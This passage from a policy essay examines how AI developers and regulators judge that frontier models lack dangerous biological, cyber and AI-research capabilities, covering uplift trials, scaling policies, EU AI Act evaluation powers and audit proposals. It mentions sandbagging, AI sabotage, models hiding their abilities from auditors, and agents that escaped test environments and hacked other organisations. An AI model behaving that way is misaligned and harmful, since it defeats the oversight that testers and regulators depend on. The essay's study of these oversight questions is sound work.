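OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to this threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

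The evidence was again mixed. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the agent scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio gave it 15 virology questions that OpenAI's o3 usually got wrong, and the agent failed on these too. But of ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the agent's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

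Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the product without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The following month, OpenAI gave almost the same explanation for treating GPT-5 as High.

Neither company had shown what novices could do in a laboratory with a model's help. Even trials of planning alone were uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic.

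### A laboratory trial with nine successes

Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in 2024 with eight participants. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the study found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, so Claude had little room to improve the results.

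A much larger study, the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, had the opposite problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose the right materials from a stock list. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

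The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making success much less likely, but also with models raising the success rate from about one person in 15 to about one in six.

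The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When successes are rare, its ends lie at roughly the observed ratio divided and multiplied by

$$e^{1.96\sqrt{1/a+1/b}}$$

where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. For four and five successes, this factor is about 3.7. For 40 and 50, it would be about 1.5. The number of participants matters mainly because a bigger trial produces more successes.

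The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. With the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the 90% power they had aimed for would take about 350 people per group.

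The top of the interval, 2.62, is slightly below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used for its planning trial. This offers little reassurance, because the two trials measured different things. Also, one more success in the language-model group would have raised the top of the interval to about 3.1, above the limit.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the language-model group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the internet group. The share of participants who reached a given step was also higher in the language-model group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result,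 but it depends on the choice of statistical model.

The trial may understate what a determined person could do, because 40% of the language-model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a working laboratory and simplified the DNA task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks, where those with language models did much better than those without (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). For one virology task, the researchers gave participants the key published paper, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model. Doing well on computer-based tasks does not establish that someone can carry out the laboratory work, but the contrast suggests that a lack of practical skill was a large part of what held novices back in the laboratory.

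The laboratory results appeared in February 2026, after all three companies had released newer models. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Its own models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

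### Which verdict triggers action now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also sets different burdens of proof for different dangers.

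The threshold for sabotage by AI systems that pursue their own goals is met if a system could plausibly do serious damage. For automated AI research, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating progress. On this wording, uncertainty about whether the AI research threshold has been met would not by itself trigger the stricter measures.

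OpenAI still acts when it is uncertain, at least in the cases it has described. In August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused whatever internal work with the model did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

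*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. It sets out safeguards for each level.

| Developer and subject | What triggers stronger measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, 2025 | Anthropic has not shown that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Anthropic, sabotage by AI, 2026 | The AI system could plausibly cause the harm |
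| Anthropic, automated AI research, 2026 | Anthropic determines that the threshold has been met |
| OpenAI, biology in 2025 and cyber in 2026 | In practice, OpenAI cannot rule the capability out |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | The model reaches a Critical Capability Level |

### What developers still rule out

Anthropic no longer claims that its leading models are unable to help with known biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it treated the model as able to help with known weapons but not to help make novel ones. It has since reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for later models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

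In cybersecurity, both companies rely on safeguards for their strongest models rather than on the models lacking the dangerous capability. Astra's Critical rating means that it was found to have the capability. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave Mythos, the version without the extra safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

Anthropic still claims that its models fall short of its threshold for AI research, but it has changed the threshold. In 2025, the threshold for stronger security was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4 scored below most of the limits in tests of AI research ability, and all the researchers in a staff survey agreed that it could not do this job. Staff see how a model performs on real work, which few tests can reproduce. But they also have a stake in the answer, and they may not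 have tried to get the model's best performance.

The 2026 threshold is instead whether a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing them and did not meet the test for acceleration. That is weaker reassurance than the verdict on Opus 4, because a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job and still be far below the new threshold. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

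A developer can also become less confident without a new test result. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### The case for precaution and its costs

A developer that acts before it has proof is protected if later evidence shows that the danger was real, as happened with Astra. Anthropic also wanted to find and fix problems with its safeguards before those safeguards became essential. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Ho and Berg think the existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they consider Anthropic's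 decision largely justified because the tests cannot rule out that possibility.

The safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. If they flag a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes as less capable in biology. A researcher studying a vaccine could therefore get a worse answer because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. Anthropic exempts some organisations it has vetted, but a student or a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify.

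Precaution can also reduce a company's incentive to test its model further. Once it has added safeguards, an expensive trial showing that they were necessary would change little, and one showing that they were unnecessary might finish after the model was out of date. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections. Nine months later, it still described the biological evidence as ambiguous. Suspicion had been enough for Anthropic to protect its own model, but it admitted that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

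Adding safeguards also does not remove the need to show absence, because the developer then has to rule out the next level. Anthropic said it was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level above, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. But one of its tests had no clear pass mark, and on two of six computational biology tasks, many of the model's answers scored above the lower limit. Anthropic also relied on one expert who questioned the model over two days. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4 at the time. Anthropic did outline the danger it had in mind in the system card, but called this work preliminary.

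The benefit of precaution also depends on whether the safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's release, criticized the company's security standard as so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

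## Who could certify that an AI model lacks a capability

No organisation yet certifies that AI models lack dangerous capabilities in the way that WHO's commissions certified that smallpox had been eradicated. Developers test their own models, write their own reports and decide whether the results are good enough for release. Outsiders check parts of this work, occasionally with legal powers but more often at the developer's invitation.

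### European law and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the European market. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The European Commission, which enforces the act, says the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

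The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and to minimise the risk of sandbagging. Where appropriate, their testers should get a version with the fewest safeguards and access to the model's internal activity. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. These rules address refusals and weak elicitation, but they set no minimum sensitivity, unlike WOAH's standard for rinderpest surveys.

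Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they search early and find nobody qualified. In that case, they can still release the model but must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge its risk. They can also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, based on quick benchmarks and the absence of any known difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment, unless it was on sale before the code came out and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

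For each model, the signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which resembles the dossier a country sent to WOAH. In it, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail, and must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. But under the code the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve that decision, whereas WOAH's members voted on whether a country was free of rinderpest.

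The Commission can also investigate models itself. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. It can demand documents and access, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act (text also published by the Future of Life Institute) lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

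The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives these evaluators broad access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers did, so that the developer can't see the test questions and train the next version to pass them. The smallpox commissioners also made their inspections harder to prepare for, by choosing the villages themselves. In urgent cases, if the Commission has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

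The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. If it doesn't, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model that a company has built but not released.

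### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies, but developers work with them voluntarily. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter noted that AISI has no regulation to enforce.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside testers had the same access as ordinary users. A few collaborations with government institutes had gone further, for example by sharing a model's written reasoning or internal documents, but access to a model's internals was still very limited. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, so at least one institute can measure what a leading model can do without those safeguards.

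A government could refuse a visit from a smallpox commission, but then its country might remain uncertified. A developer that turns down a voluntary test can usually still sell its model, so testers depend on the developer's goodwill. A testing institute may worry that if it publishes an embarrassing result, it won't get access to the next model.

METR works on similar terms. OpenAI, for example, limited what METR could recommend in its review of the gpt-oss study. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to meet the lowest standard they propose.

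### Audits with graded levels of confidence

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) published that proposal in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

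At level one, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They can prompt several versions of the model, turn its safety classifiers on and off, and see a few internal documents. At level two, the audit takes months. The auditors get some access to the model's internals, interview staff, repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and look for sandbagging. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company sells. At level three, the audit continues for several years, and the auditors have full access to every model and authority to examine any area of concern. At level four, auditors monitor the company continuously and should be able to detect deliberate deception.

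Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for frontier AI in general and level two for the leading companies in the near term. They do not think levels three and four are feasible yet. At the first two levels, auditors might find honest mistakes but would be less likely to catch a company that was hiding something. WHO's experts had the same difficulty in China, where they never learned of the outbreaks in the north.

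Auditors can also examine the wrong model. Companies keep research prototypes and versions for particular customers, and one of these may be more dangerous than the product the auditors see. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an unreleased prototype. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally.

The company would normally pay for its own audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a supervisory body that could revoke their accreditation. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that test or insure AI systems,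 so they may benefit if audits become common.

The table compares these arrangements with those for smallpox and rinderpest.

| | Disease programmes | EU code (voluntary) | Commission evaluations (law) | Institutes and METR (voluntary) | AVERI audits (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessors | WHO or WOAH | The developer | The Commission | Developer and assessor agree | The developer, with rules against shopping for a lenient auditor |
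| Who chooses what to inspect | Commissioners, for smallpox | Mostly the developer | The Commission | They negotiate | The auditor, with full freedom from level three |
| Access | Any village or health unit, for smallpox | Version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Up to everything that employees can access | Varies | Increases with each level |
| Standard dossier | Country report or application | Model Report | No separate one | No common format | Standard audit report |
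| Verdict | For smallpox, "satisfied" or "satisfied if" | Developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | Can lead to orders and fines | No standard form | Conclusion with a level of confidence |
| Renewal | Yearly for rinderpest, until global eradication | Usually every six months for the most capable models | No fixed term | No fixed term | Lapses when its assumptions no longer hold |

### What a dossier should contain

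McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological ability. It is voluntary, and it covers sets of test questions rather than trials with human participants. They consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies, and arranged their requirements under six headings:

- **Threat:** The report should explain what danger the test relates to, which results would rule the ability in or out, and what a typical question looks like.
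- **Scoring:** It should give the number of questions and explain how the developer wrote the grading criteria and checked the grading.
- **Elicitation:** It should name the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get its best performance.
- **Performance:** It should give average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
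- **Comparison:** It should explain how people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison was not feasible.
- **Interpretation:** It should state what evidence would overturn the conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

McCaslin and colleagues note that published reports often omit basic details of method, and that some developers alter a published test without clearly explaining the changes. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA into open-ended ones. That may have improved the test, but readers need to know what changed before they can compare the scores with others.

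Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra met one of the requirements under the first heading by giving thresholds for some biology tests, but OpenAI kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss secret.

Some details could help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as AISI, which would then add a statement to the report.

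STREAM assesses how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. Burma's surveyors would still have missed the children's pockmarks no matter how clearly they had described their methods.

A reviewer therefore also needs to know what the developer is taking for granted. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts should review them. For an existing model, they list three:

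- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
- The testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse than about tests of models that act on their own, as they are in their other paper on AI evaluations. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before a model gains the dangerous capability.

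Under their proposal, a developer that could not justify its assumptions would have to halt development. Since they think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, a strict regulator might have to stop most frontier development immediately. A milder rule could require the list of assumptions without the automatic halt. The list would still help a sceptical reviewer, who could identify the weakest assumption and say what evidence would support it. Smallpox commissioners had to be similarly specific when they withheld approval.

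### Rewards, deadlines and protection for people who report

The smallpox reward gave people a reason to report what officials might hide. An AI equivalent might pay anyone who showed that a model had a capability its developer had ruled out. The EU code lists bug bounties (payments for finding flaws) as one way to monitor a model after release, but it does not call for a bounty of this kind.

Such a bounty would be harder to run than the smallpox reward. A child could recognise smallpox from a picture, but only an expert could tell whether a model's plan for a weapon would work. Members of the public would also be using the version with safeguards, so their failures would be weak evidence of what the model could do without them. A successful entry could be dangerous, so the finder would have to submit it privately. An unclaimed reward would be good evidence that the model lacks the capability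 only if many skilled people had tried to claim it.

Signatories to the EU code also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is meant to encourage openness, but a report could still lead to an investigation and a large fine. Like the officials who hid smallpox cases, a company may therefore prefer not to report an incident.

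Employees can report what their company would rather hide, as junior health workers could with smallpox. The code lists a policy against retaliation as a sign of a healthy company, but only as an example. The drafting experts thought existing law left gaps and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for anonymous reports. None of these measures pays the employee, who may be risking a well-paid job.

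Signatories may not retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The code also suggests surveying staff on whether they know how to raise concerns, much as smallpox assessors asked villagers about the reward. If nobody knows how to report a problem, a lack of reports is weak evidence that there are no problems.

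### What a developer would gain

Certification let countries stop vaccinating people against smallpox, and freedom from rinderpest could help them trade livestock. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to stopping vaccination would be permission to remove safeguards that block legitimate work. Anthropic once said it might remove such safeguards from Claude Opus 4.

But the companies with the most burdensome safeguards have the most capable models, which are the least likely to pass. A weak model might pass easily, but its developer would gain little because it probably has few such safeguards to remove.

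Brundage and colleagues suggest other rewards. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and governments could make an audit a condition of their contracts. AI companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, which could set back their whole industry as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power. But each company would benefit from the others' audits even if it skipped its own, so this shared interest may not be enough to make companies volunteer.

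### Certifying a model that lasts only months

A country could remain free of rinderpest for decades, but a company may replace an AI model within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had moved on to version 5.2 before the end of the year. If an audit begins when a model is released and takes three months, and the company replaces the model after six, buyers can rely on the result for only the last three months it is on sale.

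A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become obsolete when tools or safeguards change. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change. The EU code requires an update if a model's abilities change materially and, for the most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the company is about to release a better model.

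Auditors could avoid starting over with each version of a model by assessing how well its developer finds dangerous abilities, much as WHO's commissioners assessed a country's surveillance. The developer could show that its testers recover hidden abilities from reference models, then use the same methods on each new version. An auditor would still have to check that the methods worked on the new version, because a more capable model might be better at hiding its abilities.

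### Who could sit on the panel

WHO put sceptical experts from neighbouring countries on Indonesia's smallpox commission. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be experts from rival companies. They have the expertise to find a hidden ability, but they could also learn trade secrets or profit by exaggerating a danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have still assessed each other's systems, so rivals can do some of the assessment when both sides agree.

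Strict rules on independence would exclude many of the people who know most about these models. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. AISI has recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who bring expertise but may still have friends or financial ties at their former employers. Insurers, hospitals and banks could nominate more sceptical members, because they would bear some of the losses if a model were wrongly certified. These members would need technical help. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few of them could read it under a confidentiality agreement.

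### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the compact. One is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Another is that developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.

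The announcement does not say who would choose the experts, what they could inspect or what would happen if a developer refused. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain has also offered the institute's expertise to companies and other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so for now these checks would remain voluntary in Britain.

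Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Without China, the compact would leave out developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models anyone in a signatory country could still download. WHO likewise needed China's cooperation to certify the end of smallpox.
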